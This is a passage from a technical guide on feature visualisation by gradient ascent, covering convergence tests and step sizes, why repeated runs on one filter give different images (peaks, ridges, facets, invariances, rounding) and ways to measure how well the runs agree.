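Plain gradient ascent keeps improving over exponentially more steps, which Olah and colleagues take as a sign that it hasn't converged and is moving very slowly. An image that has hardly changed over the last hundred steps may therefore still be far from its maximum.

A run can look finished while parts of the image are still far from their final state. As a simplified model, suppose the image is a sum of patterns, and each pattern closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to its final strength at every step. A pattern that closes 10% per step is 99% complete after 44 steps, while one that closes 0.01% per step needs about 46,000. By step 100, the fast pattern has finished, and over the next 100 steps the slow one closes only 1% of its remaining gap, so the picture appears to stand still.

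It is better to compare the image after 500 steps with the image after 1,000 than with the image after 600, because each doubling gives the slow patterns as many additional steps to develop as they have already had.

### The doubling test

If a run uses random transformations, the activation recorded at each step is a poor measure of progress. It is measured on the transformed image, so it may rise because the image has improved or because the new rotation happens to activate the filter more strongly.

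Suppose the activation has a standard deviation of 10% across random transformations. The difference between two recorded values then has a standard deviation of 14%, which would hide a real gain of 2%. Averaging over 16 random transformations for each image reduces this to 3.5%, which is still too much. Using the same 16 transformations for both images works better, because a rotation that raises one image's score tends to raise the other's too, so much of the effect cancels in the difference.

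The test goes as follows.

1. Pick about ten filters at random from the layer.
2. Run each one for more steps than you expect to need, and save the image at 128, 256, 512, 1,024 steps and so on.
3. After the run, compute the activation of each saved image, either untransformed or averaged over one fixed set of transformations.
4. Work out the percentage gain for each doubling.

Point 2 takes a single run in Lucent. The "thresholds" setting accepts a list of step counts, and the program saves an image at each one and stops at the largest.

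The untransformed activation measures the filter's response to the picture as people will see it. The average activation over a fixed set of transformations is a better guide to whether the run has finished, because it is closer to what the run maximises. The two measures can move differently, since an image may lose a little untransformed activation while it becomes less sensitive to rotation.

Some methods change their settings during the run, so to compare step counts you would need a separate run for each count, all from the same starting noise. In Xplique, the random crops shrink by default from 50% of the image size at the first step to 5% at the last. Halfway through a run of 512 steps, the program has used only the larger crops, so the image differs from the result of a complete run of 256. The same applies to the runs in which Szokalski and Modrzejewski blurred the gradient, because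 the blur fades as the run goes on.

Here is an example with invented activations for one filter.

| Steps | Activation of the saved image | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.0 | – |
| 256 | 7.1 | 78% |
| 512 | 8.9 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 9.4 | 5.6% |
| 2,048 | 9.5 | 1.1% |

A reasonable rule is to stop when doubling the number of steps raises the activation by less than 2%, which happens here at 2,048 steps. The image at 1,024 steps already has 99% of that activation, so 1,024 steps would be sensible for the rest of the layer if the other test filters behave similarly. The image at 512 steps has 94%, which may be good enough for a first look.

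The 2% rule can miss a slow climb. If each further doubling of the steps added 1.9%, ten doublings would add 21%, although they would take 1,024 times as many steps. The rule can also miss a late jump, where the activation stays level for a long time and then rises as a new part of the pattern forms. The picture may also keep changing while its activation stays the same, which you can check by computing a similarity score between the saved images. The test can't detect a higher maximum that only a different start would reach.

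Percentage gains stop making sense when the activation starts near or below zero. For the brain's motion area, Bladon and Bent report a predicted activation of −0.21 for random noise and 0.49 for the optimised image. Each gain is then better expressed as a share of the total rise since the start, which here is 0.70.

### Signs of too few steps

After too few steps, the image still contains traces of the starting noise, such as speckles or patches of colour in the same places. You can recognise them by comparing the image side by side with a saved copy of the starting image. The comparison is only informative for the part of the image that affects the objective, because the ascent doesn't change the rest.

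Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualised one feature at three stages of the generator's image-making process. At two stages, the images showed a human figure, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4. At the third, the images were plain and resembled the starting picture, and the activation reached only 1.8. More steps might have produced a figure there too, or the feature may respond weakly at that stage.

Stopping early also makes runs disagree when they would eventually have agreed. Take the two-pixel filter from the worked example, with weights (0.6, −0.8), and add a second run from (−0.80, −0.60), the opposite of the first start. After one step the two images are (0.99, −0.14) and (−0.14, −0.99), which are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. After two steps they are 45° apart, and after ten steps less than 0.2°. Someone who stopped after one step would report two unrelated images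 for a filter that has only one, so it is best to do the doubling test before comparing runs.

More steps are unlikely to fix a plain grey image. Lucent's documentation warns that this result sometimes occurs, especially without random transformations, and suggests that it happens because the optimiser can't find a better image nearby. In the documentation's example, stronger starting noise solved the problem.

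### Signs of too large a step

Close to a maximum, the activation often falls off like an upside-down bowl. If d is the distance from the maximum and k describes how sharply the bowl curves, the activation lies ½kd² below its peak. One step of plain ascent with step size s then changes the distance to

new d = (1 − s × k) × d.

With k = 1 and s = 0.1, the distance to the maximum shrinks by 10% at each step. With s = 1.9, it also shrinks by 10%, but the image jumps to the other side of the maximum every time. With s = 2.1, the distance grows by 10% at each step.

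With a real image, the activation curves more sharply in some directions than in others, so the same step size can be too large for one pattern and too small for another. Typical signs of too large a step are stripes that swap light and dark from one step to the next, large areas stuck at pure black or white, and an activation that is lower in one saved image than in the one before. If you see these, you can repeat the run with half the step size and twice as many steps.

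When a program scales the gradient to the same length at every step, the image can't settle. In fchollet's code, the image moves a distance of 10 each step even when it is next to the maximum, so it keeps jumping back and forth around that point. The activation may look level even though the image is still moving. Reducing the step size towards the end of the run solves this.

You probably don't need to tune the step size for every filter. Erhan and colleagues found that the same step size worked best for all units in a layer. Their networks were small, with images of at most 28 × 28 pixels, so it's worth checking this on a few filters of a larger network.

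### When long runs make the image worse

In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's tests, images converged at 100 steps, and running for 1,000 to 2,000 steps added high-frequency artefacts. *FAME* (2026) reports a similar result for a related technique that optimises a map of the image regions behind a classifier's decision. After 300 iterations the maps changed little, and further iterations mainly added activation in the background. But Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps for their published images, so there is no general limit. Whether artefacts build up depends on the network and on how strongly the constraints suppress them.

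You can't detect the problem from the activation alone, because the artefacts can raise it. Bladon and Bent made a greyscale image and a colour image for the face area, each in 3,000 steps. The colour image, which has three times as many numbers to adjust, acquired a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture. Its activation was 0.343, higher than the 0.339 of the greyscale image, which they consider more faithful.

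They also tried starting at low resolution and allowing fine detail only later, so that the overall shape forms first. With this change, their measure of how selectively the image activates the face area rose from 3.59 to 13.33. Changing the order in which detail appears may therefore help more than changing the number of steps.

The images saved for the doubling test are also useful here when viewed in order. If the later ones gain only fine texture, the step count at which the activation had nearly levelled off is enough.

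### What it costs

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The last block of VGG16 has layers of 512 filters. With Gildenblat's settings, one such layer would take

900 steps × 10 runs × 512 filters = 4,608,000 forward and backward passes.

At an assumed speed of 100 steps per second, that takes about 13 hours. A large network can take far longer. Szokalski and Modrzejewski needed about a minute for 100 steps on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and at that speed the same job would take 32 days. Random crops multiply the work further. With Xplique's defaults, 10 runs for each of 512 filters would send 42 million crops through the network.

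Larger images are slower too, since doubling the width and height quadruples the number of pixels. Lucent can optimise several images in one batch, which usually makes better use of the graphics processor, although the arithmetic for each image stays the same.

A doubling test on ten filters, with one run of 4,096 steps each, takes 40,960 steps, less than 1% of the full job. If 512 steps turn out to be enough, the total falls from 4.6 million steps to 2.6 million. The steps saved would allow seven more runs on every filter.

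## Why repeated runs on one filter give different images

In some early experiments, Erhan and colleagues found that most runs on the same unit led to roughly the same pattern and that the final activations were close together, though the paper doesn't list the activation values. They made nine runs for each unit, each starting from an image whose pixels were random numbers between 0 and 1. Their networks had three hidden layers and were trained on either 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits or 12 × 12 pixel patches of photographs.

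This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the image and could easily have many local maxima. They thought that either they had been lucky every time or each unit's response had close to a single peak. When they tried 20 × 20 patches, the runs no longer converged on one image. They suspected that larger patches vary too much for a single simple picture. The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, since a digit image has 784 pixels and a 20 × 20 patch has only 400.

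For a unit with several local maxima, they suggest averaging the images, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. In their figures they mostly kept the highest-activation image of the nine. Averaging can destroy the pattern. For example, a light-to-dark edge and a dark-to-light edge average to plain grey. Keeping the highest can also mislead. In Bladon and Bent's five runs for the brain's face area, the image with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. Showing all the images takes more space but loses nothing, while the loss from the other two options depends on the shape of the filter's response.

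### One peak, separate peaks and ridges

If we again use images of two pixels and keep their length at 1, each image is a point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, where θ is an angle. We write w·x for the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x.

The simplest response has one peak:

a(x) = w·x.

As in the earlier worked example, the runs agree and restarts add nothing.

A filter that responds to either of two patterns can have separate peaks:

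a(x) = the larger of w1·x and w2·x, with w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 0.8).

On the circle, this is the larger of cos θ and 0.8 × sin θ. One peak is the image (1, 0), with an activation of 1, and the other is (0, 1), with an activation of 0.8. The two expressions are equal at 51.3° and 231.3°. These angles are opposite each other, so they divide the circle in half, and half of the random starts reach each peak.

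With nine runs, the chance that at least one reaches the higher peak is 1 − 1/2⁹, or 99.8%. Someone who keeps only the highest-scoring run will therefore almost always show (1, 0) and leave out the other pattern, which about half of the runs found. If you average the two images and rescale the result to length 1, you get (0.71, 0.71), which has an activation of 0.71, lower than at either peak.

A second pattern doesn't always have its own peak. Suppose w2 still has length 0.8 but points only 30° away from w1. For the image that matches w2 exactly, w2·x is 0.8 but w1·x is cos 30°, or 0.87. The ascent therefore continues towards w1, so every run produces the same image and no number of restarts will produce the second pattern.

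The third shape is a ridge, where a continuous range of images has the same activation:

a(x) = √((w1·x)² + (w2·x)²), with w1 and w2 perpendicular and of equal length.

The example uses three pixels because with only two, every image of length 1 would give the same activation. Let w1 = (1, 0, 0) and w2 = (0, 1, 0). The first two entries of the gradient are then the image's first two pixels divided by the activation, and the third entry is zero.

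A run from (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) starts with an activation of 0.6 and a gradient of (0.8, 0.6, 0). With a step size of 1, the first update and rescaling give (0.72, 0.54, 0.45), with an activation of 0.89. The third pixel keeps shrinking while the first two stay in the ratio 4 to 3, and the run ends at (0.80, 0.60, 0). A run from (−0.36, 0.48, 0.80) ends at (−0.60, 0.80, 0). Both final images have an activation of 1, but their cosine similarity is zero.

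Every image of the form (cos φ, sin φ, 0) is a maximum here, and these equally good images form a circle. The gradient never changes φ, so the starting noise determines its value. Keeping the highest-scoring run would pick one of these images arbitrarily.

A real ridge is unlikely to be perfectly level. Suppose w2 has a length of 0.9 instead of 1. The activation along the circle never falls below 0.9, but the only maxima are now (1, 0, 0) and its opposite. A run that starts on the circle at φ = 45° is at about 20° after 10 steps and about 1° after 40. Runs that are long enough all end at one of these two images, so the results don't show that the filter responds at least 90% as strongly to every image between them on the circle. Finished runs on a sloping ridge therefore make the filter look less varied than it is, even though unfinished runs can make a filter look more varied.

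### Pose, expression and mirror images

A ridge would explain why Gildenblat's runs on one filter of the face detector often produced what he took to be the same face with different poses and expressions. If turning the head hardly changes the filter's activation, the gradient does little to turn it, so the pose in the finished image depends on the starting noise. The same applies to a smile or an open mouth, if those also hardly change the activation.

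Gildenblat did not test this explanation. Separate peaks could produce the same pictures, for example if the filter responded to each profile but much less to a frontal view. To tell the two apart, you could photograph one head at many angles and plot the filter's activation against the angle. The line would be nearly level if there were a ridge, but would dip around the frontal view if there were separate peaks.

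His random horizontal flips are another possible reason for the differences. If the program flips the image before half of the steps, it effectively maximises

A(x) = ½ × (a(x) + a(Fx)),

where Fx is the mirror image of x. Flipping twice restores the original, so A(Fx) = A(x). Every solution therefore has a mirror image with exactly the same score, whatever the filter responds to. Random rotations don't change this if turns to the left and right are equally likely. Mirrored starting noise is also as likely as the original, so in the long run as many faces will look left as right.

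Suppose a filter's activation is 10 for a face looking left, 4 for a face looking right and 6 for a frontal face. With random flips, both side views average 7, while the frontal view stays at 6. The runs would show faces looking both ways, and someone might conclude that the filter ignores direction. Measuring the finished images without flips would correct this, because one group would score 10 and the other 4. If the frontal face scored 8 instead of 6, the runs would favour it over both side views and hide the left-facing view, which has the highest activation.

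Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016) worked on a comparable problem in face recognition. In *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks*, they tried to recover a face from its embedding, a list of 128 numbers that the network FaceNet computes from a photograph. FaceNet's training brings the embeddings of different photographs of one person close together, so in theory all poses of that person should have the same embedding. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and 128 numbers leave most of them undetermined.

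They supplied the missing information with a guiding image, a second face. The result's activations in FaceNet's intermediate layers also had to resemble those of the guiding image. The identity came from the embedding, and the pose and expression came from the guiding image. If the guiding image had too little weight, the result often consisted of many fragments of faces, and if it had too much, the result was almost a copy of the guiding image. With suitable weights, they could transfer one person's features onto another person's face in a video.

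Without any constraints, their runs ended close to the starting image. Very strong smoothing reduced the influence of the guiding image's features, but different random starts could give drastically different faces, sometimes of the wrong age or gender. They also show mathematically that in the limit of very strong smoothing, a continuous range of solutions generally breaks up into a finite number of local optima. They don't draw this connection, but it may explain why the runs differed so much.

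FaceNet's tolerance is only partial. Zhmoginov and Sandler report an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 between embeddings of different photographs of the same person, where identical embeddings give 1. A sloping ridge is therefore a better model than a level one, even for a network whose training rewards ignoring the pose. The dlib detector is trained to find faces, not to tell people apart, so the comparison with its filters is even looser.

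They also describe a penalty on the difference between an image and its mirror image. It would stop runs from differing in which way a face is turned, but it would also push the image towards symmetry when the filter responds most to profiles. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) describes a more direct approach, which searches for the preferred inputs of model neurons by adjusting the shape, texture and pose of a 3D object instead of pixels. The model neurons are based on area V4 of the macaque's visual cortex. Because pose is a separate setting, you could turn the object and measure how much the activation changes.

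### Facets in deeper layers

Photographs of one class often fall into distinct groups. Bell peppers, for instance, may be red, yellow or green, whole or cut open, alone or in a pile. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, looked for such groups in what a single unit responds to and called them facets. They used a close relative of AlexNet and did the following for each class:

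1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record the activations of a late layer for each, as a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Reduce each list to two numbers, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map, and divide the map into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Run activation maximisation from each average instead of from random noise.

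The ten images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", some images showed rows of seats and others the building from outside. The network scored some "grocery store" images higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store".

For hidden units, they clustered the 1,000 photographs or patches, out of 50,000, that activated each unit most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, facets differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they also differed in the number and kind of objects. But they picked the published examples by hand to show diverse units, so we can't use them to estimate what share of filters has several facets. Some units in later layers also seemed to mix different subjects, such as a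 turtle and a scuba diver, but polysemantic filters are a separate question.

To see what happens between two facets, they chose two photographs of a class from different clusters, made a series of eight blends between them, and started a run from each blend. The results usually jumped from one facet to the other, rather than changing gradually as you might expect if the activation had a ridge between the facets. For "ostrich", the images showed either large heads against a blue sky or whole birds on a grassy plain, but no mixture of the two. This is good evidence for separate peaks, though they judged the images by eye and only for a few classes.

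Two of their series fit this pattern less neatly. One series for "fishing reel" began with a photograph of a fisherman against water and sky, but the first two runs gave a close-up of a reel, and the fisherman appeared only from the third image on. For "bell pepper", starts from a stuffed pepper, a cut-open pepper and blends of the two all seemed to give whole peppers.

Nguyen and colleagues offer several explanations for the peppers. Stuffed and whole peppers share shiny skin and colours, so the starting image may not bias the run enough towards a stuffed pepper. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers. Whole peppers are also more common, which may give them a larger basin of attraction. The two-pixel example with patterns 30° apart shows how the first explanation could work. A stuffed pepper may raise the activation considerably without having a peak of its own.

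The starting averages may also contribute some of the variety. The runs redrew the main object but often kept the average's colours and overall layout, so a blue sky in a finished image may come from the 15 photographs and not from the unit. The number ten also comes from the clustering. The researchers set it by hand and say that finding the true number of facets remains an open problem.

Restarts from random noise may find fewer facets than starts from photographs. If each pixel of a 224 × 224 image varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over a quarter of the image has a standard deviation of only 0.1/112, or about 0.0009, so any two such starts look like the same flat grey from a distance. Photographs differ in their broad colours and layout, which seem to steer a run towards one facet. Noise with more large-scale variation, which Fourier coordinates can provide,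 may therefore give more varied results.

Some units give the same result even from very different starts. Nguyen and colleagues started runs for one hidden unit from images as different as a white photocopier and a truck, and both led to a yellow dog. *NeuroVolve* (2025) reports something similar for models that predict brain activity. Images optimised from different photographs for the same person's brain regions shared a consistent set of visual features. But the comparison used only the 50 highest-scoring images out of 1,000, so it may leave out runs that ended at a lower peak.

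Facets can also appear side by side in one image. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, enlarged the image from 224 to 768 pixels on each side and ran 10,000 steps instead of 2,000. His image for "lemon" then contained whole lemons and slices, near and far away. He changed both settings at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The extra space probably matters more, since each part of a large image can develop almost independently, like a separate run.

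### Invariances in early layers

Nguyen and colleagues saw no clear facets in the first two layers, but units there may still respond to more than one image. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues looked for ridges instead. They took the idea from complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever the light and dark bars fall. The standard model of such a cell adds the squared responses of two filters whose stripes differ only by a shift of a quarter of a cycle. The ridge formula above is the square root of this sum, so it has the same maxima.

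They first tested a less perfect model, which combines several cells that each respond best to a different position of the stripes. Its activation stays above 80% of the maximum at every position but reaches the maximum at only one. When they optimised six images without encouraging differences between them, four converged on that position. Someone looking at these images would probably conclude that the position matters a great deal.

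To find the missing images, they optimised a whole batch at once with the objective

sum of the activations + α × sum of log P(x) + λ × smallest distance between any two images.

P(x) is the probability of an image x under a model of natural images, and λ sets how strongly the images have to differ. The method measures the distance between two images by their activations in the layer before the unit, and uses the smallest distance between any pair. This forces even the two most similar images to move apart, whereas the average distance would allow the images to form two tight groups far from each other.

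Then they applied the method to VGG-19, an image classifier from the same family as VGG16. For each unit, they tried values of λ from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest value that left the average activation above 90% of its maximum. In the layer conv3_1, which has 256 filters, this increased the smallest distance at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold for some units. Units in a copy of the network with random weights gained much less, so the tolerance comes mostly from training rather than the network's structure.

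The hundredfold figure can mislead because it is relative to the distance without the λ term. If two ordinary runs give almost identical images, that distance is tiny, and even a modest increase is a large multiple. The twofold minimum is more informative because it holds for every unit in the layer. The distance measure may also count differences that a person would barely notice. Still, the images made with the λ term vary clearly where ordinary restarts gave similar ones, so agreement between runs isn't enough to show that a filter responds to only one thing.

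They describe two kinds of unit at opposite ends of a range. Texture detectors respond to a pattern, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fall. Shape detectors respond to a form at a fixed place, such as a circle in the lower half of the patch, but tolerate changes in its size and colour. When they repeated the work on the early layers of ResNet-50, they found less variety and almost no such texture detectors. Two networks can therefore differ in how much their repeated runs vary, even if they were trained on the same photographs.

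A quick way to test whether two clearly different images lie on a ridge is to average them, rescale the average to the original length and measure the activation. The activation falls to 0.71 for the two separate peaks above but stays at 1 for two images a right angle apart on the level ridge. Cadena and colleagues ran this test on all 15 pairs among six images of each unit. The activation stayed high for shape detectors and fell substantially for texture detectors.

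If activation falls at the average of two result images, a ridge of high activation could still connect them. Texture detectors respond to their texture at any position, but the average of two shifted grids is often a muddle of lines, not a grid at a position in between. Similarly, the average of two heads facing different ways is a double exposure, not a frontal view.

### Differences that come from the procedure

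Random transformations can make two runs differ even when they start from the same image, because each run uses a different random sequence of shifts and rotations. Near a peak, the gradient pulls the image back after each disturbance, but along a level ridge it doesn't, so the disturbances add up. If each step turned a head in the image by a random angle with a standard deviation of half a degree, the total rotation after 900 steps would have a standard deviation of 0.5 × √900, or 15 degrees.

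The choice of objective can also create a ridge. If you maximise the average activation over the whole map, moving the pattern sideways hardly changes the score, except near the edges. Cadena and colleagues maximised a single position for this reason. With the whole-map objective, you can't infer the filter's own tolerance to shifts from a pattern that appears in different places in different runs.

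Generative models can add randomness. Some methods use them to sample several images with high activation instead of searching for a single maximum. If the generator takes random numbers as well as the code that the program optimises, those numbers may change the background or lighting between runs. Keeping the numbers fixed prevents these differences, which have nothing to do with the filter.

Even with every random choice fixed, the arithmetic may not repeat exactly. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs. Because the sums are rounded, a different order can give a different total. In half precision, a 16-bit number format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 because the format has no value for 2,049. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 2,048 unchanged, while adding the two ones first and then 2,048 gives 2,050.

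Such errors start small but can grow. An error of one part in a million that grew by 2% at each step would be as large as the image itself after about 700 steps. Bladon and Bent ran their network in half precision and found that runs diverged even when they used the same seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random numbers a program draws. The results for the face area remained face-like, so the errors changed the details more than the content.

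Their five runs with different seeds gave a similar result. All the images for the face area contained facial features, but in different arrangements. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because they replaced one of the five images with the clearest face their program had ever produced.

Carloni reports the same kind of variation in ordinary image classifiers. He ran six optimisations from one noise image, with identical settings and a fixed seed, and still got six different images. He shows the results for eight classes and considers the variation useful because it reveals more of what a unit has learned. But he doesn't measure how much the images differ or compare them with runs from new noise, so it's unclear whether reusing the starting image made them more alike.

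He also doesn't identify the cause. His standard settings included random jitter and a clipping step that uses random numbers. If a program sets the seed only once, before the first run, later runs draw different random numbers from the same sequence. The cause could also be differences in arithmetic, or both.

To separate the causes, you can save the random shifts, rotations and other choices from one run and replay them in the others. The table shows which causes remain in each case.

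| Starting noise | Random choices during the run | Possible causes of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Replayed | Arithmetic |
| Same | New | Random choices, arithmetic |
| New | Replayed | Starting noise, arithmetic |
| New | New | All three |

If the images in the first row already differ as much as those in the last, new starting noise adds little variety. The filter may still have a ridge or several peaks, since small rounding errors can lead to large differences in either case. Repeating the first row in 32-bit single precision would show how much of the variation comes from rounding.

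## Measuring how well the runs agree

People usually judge how well runs agree by looking at the images, as with Gildenblat's faces and Carloni's six images per class. Measuring agreement takes little extra work, because every finished run already provides an activation and an image to compare.

### Comparing the final activations

Comparing the runs means setting all the finished images to the same contrast and then computing each one's activation as in the doubling test. The spread, which is the highest activation minus the lowest, is easiest to read as a share of the highest. If four runs end at 9.5, 9.4, 9.4 and 9.1, the spread is 0.4/9.5, or about 4%.

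Whether a 4% spread is small depends on how close the runs are to their maxima. If the last doubling of the steps raised the activation by 5%, runs approaching the same maximum could easily differ by 4%. If it raised the activation by only 0.5%, a 4% spread suggests different maxima.

In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke et al. built a network that predicts the responses of neurons in the macaque's visual cortex. They ran gradient ascent from 50 random starts for each neuron and kept only the images with a high predicted activation, about 22 per neuron on average. Dropping weak runs makes sense if you want to know what excites a neuron most, but it also removes some of the disagreement between runs, so anyone who does it should report how many runs they dropped.

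The activations and the images together allow four readings.

| Final activations | Images | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | One peak | Search for different images that also activate the filter |
| Similar | Different | A ridge, or several equally high peaks | Measure the activation of the averaged image |
| Different | Different | Unequal peaks, or unfinished runs | Continue the weaker runs |
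| Different | Similar | One pattern, more fully developed in some runs | Continue the weaker runs |

People over-interpret the first row most often. Cadena and colleagues showed with their simulated cell that runs can agree even when many other images activate the cell almost as strongly.

In the last row, the images may also differ in a way the image measure misses. Two images can share the same shapes while one has a fine texture that raises its activation. "Similar" in the second column therefore means similar by the particular measure used.

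### What the image measures compare

When you compare restarts, you have to decide which similarity measure to use. Nguyen and colleagues raise this question for methods that force two images apart, but they don't answer it. They mention a face-detecting unit in CaffeNet that responded to both human and lion faces. A measure of coarse layout might rate the two kinds of face as similar, while a measure of subject matter would separate them.

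Any measure of agreement should cover only the part of the image that affects the objective, because leftover starting noise elsewhere makes any two runs look less alike. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, measured distances only inside a mask. They built the mask from the pixels that stood out most in a neuron's preferred image, kept the largest connected region and smoothed its edge.

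The simplest measure is the correlation between pixel values:

r = sum of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √(sum of (x − mean of x)² × sum of (y − mean of y)²).

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and ignores overall brightness and contrast, but it is very sensitive to position. If two copies of a striped pattern repeat every 8 pixels, moving one copy 2 pixels across the stripes lowers r from 1 to 0, and moving it 4 pixels lowers r to −1. A program can correct for this by trying many shifts of one image and of its mirror image, then keeping the highest r.

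Shifts of up to 16 pixels in each direction give 33 × 33 × 2 = 2,178 alignments, so the highest correlation will be well above zero even for unrelated images. If chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.1, a highest value of 0.3 would not be surprising. Alignment also doesn't correct for rotation, size or pose, so two views of the same head will still get a low score.

Other measures compare network activations instead of pixels. For example, you can compute the cosine similarity between two images' activations in one layer of the network under study. A shifted pattern then counts as different. Averaging each filter's activation map first removes this sensitivity to position, but it also discards information about how the parts of the image are arranged.

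Three ready-made measures use other networks to compare images. LPIPS compares activations at matching positions in an image classifier such as AlexNet or VGG, and weights the differences to fit people's judgements of distorted image patches. DreamSim combines several vision networks, tuned on people's judgements of which of two images is closer to a third. CLIP similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, produces for the two images.

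| Measure | Mostly ignores | Common mistake it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned pixel correlation | Brightness, contrast, shifts, mirroring | Rates two poses of one object as unrelated |
| Layer of the studied network | Whatever that layer doesn't represent | Rates images as alike because both activate the filter |
| LPIPS | Small distortions | Rates a shifted copy as different |
| DreamSim | Small changes in texture and position | Merges textures that the filter distinguishes |
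| CLIP similarity | Exact shape, pose and placement | Merges different views of one subject |

At least two of these measures are worth computing. If aligned correlation is low but CLIP similarity is high, the runs may show the same kind of object in different poses. CLIP is less useful for filters in early layers, because captions rarely describe small patches of stripes or colour.

### Why the studied network is a biased judge

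A filter computes its activation from the previous layer, so any two images that activate it strongly must have something in common in that layer, even if they look quite different.

A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. Let the filter's weights be a list w of length 1, and let the previous layer's activations for two images be lists u and v, also of length 1. Suppose both images give the filter an activation of 0.9. Then u and v each lie within 25.8° of w, so they are at most 51.7° apart, and their cosine similarity is at least

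2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62.

The high activation alone guarantees this score. At an activation of 0.3, the lower limit is −0.82, which guarantees almost nothing. The bias is therefore worst when the filter's weights account for most of the activity in the layer.

Using a different network avoids this problem, but only if it really is different. LPIPS with a VGG network is a poor choice for judging images made from VGG16. Even two separately trained classifiers may share biases because they were trained on the same photographs.

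The reviewers of Willeke et al. raised a related objection. The study built its model of the neurons on a ResNet-50, then compared the resulting images with patterns found in artificial networks. One reviewer asked whether the images only reflected what the ResNet had already learned, and both wanted the study to try other kinds of network.

### Checking a measure against people

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes one way to collect human judgements, the odd-one-out task. People see three images and pick the one that differs most from the other two, which implies that those two are the closest pair. You can test a measure by counting how often its closest pair matches the human choice. Random guessing would match a third of the time.

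A metric that works well on photographs may not work well on filter images. LPIPS and DreamSim were trained on human judgements of images that look much more natural than most filter images. Testing the metric on a hundred triplets of your own filter images would be more relevant than any published score.

Willeke et al. made a comparison of this kind with images that excite neurons. They trained a small network to place similar images close together on a two-dimensional map. Separately, they showed 25 people two sets of nine images. One set came from neurons recorded in a single session, along one path through the brain tissue, and the other from neurons picked at random across sessions. People judged the single-session set more consistent in 73% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

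People found it easier to identify sessions with tighter groups on the map, but the correlation was only 0.33 in absolute value, which accounts for about 11% of the variation between sessions. Noise in the human answers may explain some of this weakness. Still, a measure this weakly correlated with human answers is better suited to averages over many images than to decisions about a single pair.

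Their map also ignores certain differences by design, because the network learned during training to treat rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of an image as the same. Images of one neuron from different starts often differed in these ways, so they are close together on the map partly because of the training. This is sensible for studying what neurons respond to, but it would hide these differences when measuring how much restarts vary.

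### Same filter against different filters

An average similarity of 0.7 among ten images of one filter means little if images of different filters average 0.68. Images of different filters can be this similar because they share the same constraints and contrast setting, and often the same general subject matter, as with Gildenblat's faces.

*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that, in models of the human brain, the images for different voxels in the same region had very similar visual properties. Voxels are the small cubes into which a brain scan divides tissue. Someone who saw only repeated runs for a single voxel might think a pattern was specific to that voxel when the whole region shares it.

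The baseline has to come from the same layer and the same settings:

1. Pick a sample of filters from the layer and make the same number of runs for each, with new starting noise every time.
2. For one filter, compute the similarity of every pair of its images. Ten runs give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
3. Compute the similarity between each of these images and each image of the other filters.
4. Compare every same-filter pair with every different-filter pair, and report the share of comparisons in which the same-filter pair is the more similar one. Count ties as half.

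The result estimates the probability P that a random same-filter pair is more similar than a random different-filter pair. For example, three runs might give same-filter similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and four different-filter pairs might have similarities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.8 is higher than all four, and the 0.6 and 0.5 are each higher than three, so the estimate of P is 10/12, or 0.83.

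A P of 1 means every same-filter pair is more similar than every different-filter pair. A P of 0.5 means that, by this measure, the images carry no information about which filter they came from. Because P depends only on the order of the similarities, you can compare it across measures with different scales.

Values between 0.5 and 1 need some care when a filter has several facets. Suppose five of the ten runs find one facet and five find another, and the two facets resemble each other no more than different filters do. The 20 pairs within a facet always win and the 25 pairs across facets win half the time, so

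P = (20 + 25 × 0.5) / 45 = 0.72.

Both patterns are perfectly repeatable, yet P is well below 1. If nine runs agree and one is unrelated, P is 0.90. Plotting the 45 similarities as well is therefore useful, because two separate humps suggest distinct facets.

The 45 pairs come from ten images, so they aren't independent. One bad image affects nine of them. To estimate the uncertainty for a whole layer, you can compute P for each filter and resample the filters instead of the pairs.

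Reusing the same ten seeds for every filter can also bias the baseline. Run 3 of one filter and run 3 of another then start from the same noise, and any of that noise left in the final images makes them look more alike. Leaving out pairs of runs from different filters that share a seed removes this bias.

Ding and colleagues made a similar comparison for 399 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, but between two models of the neurons instead of between restarts. An image from one model was more similar to the other model's image for the same neuron than to its images for other, randomly chosen neurons, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁵³. The p-value rules out chance but doesn't measure the size of the difference, so P is more useful to report.

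They also show how to put a distance on a meaningful scale. For each neuron they made 20 images that differ as much as possible while keeping a high predicted activation, and computed the average distance d between them. The diversity index is

D = (d − d_lower) / (d_upper − d_lower),

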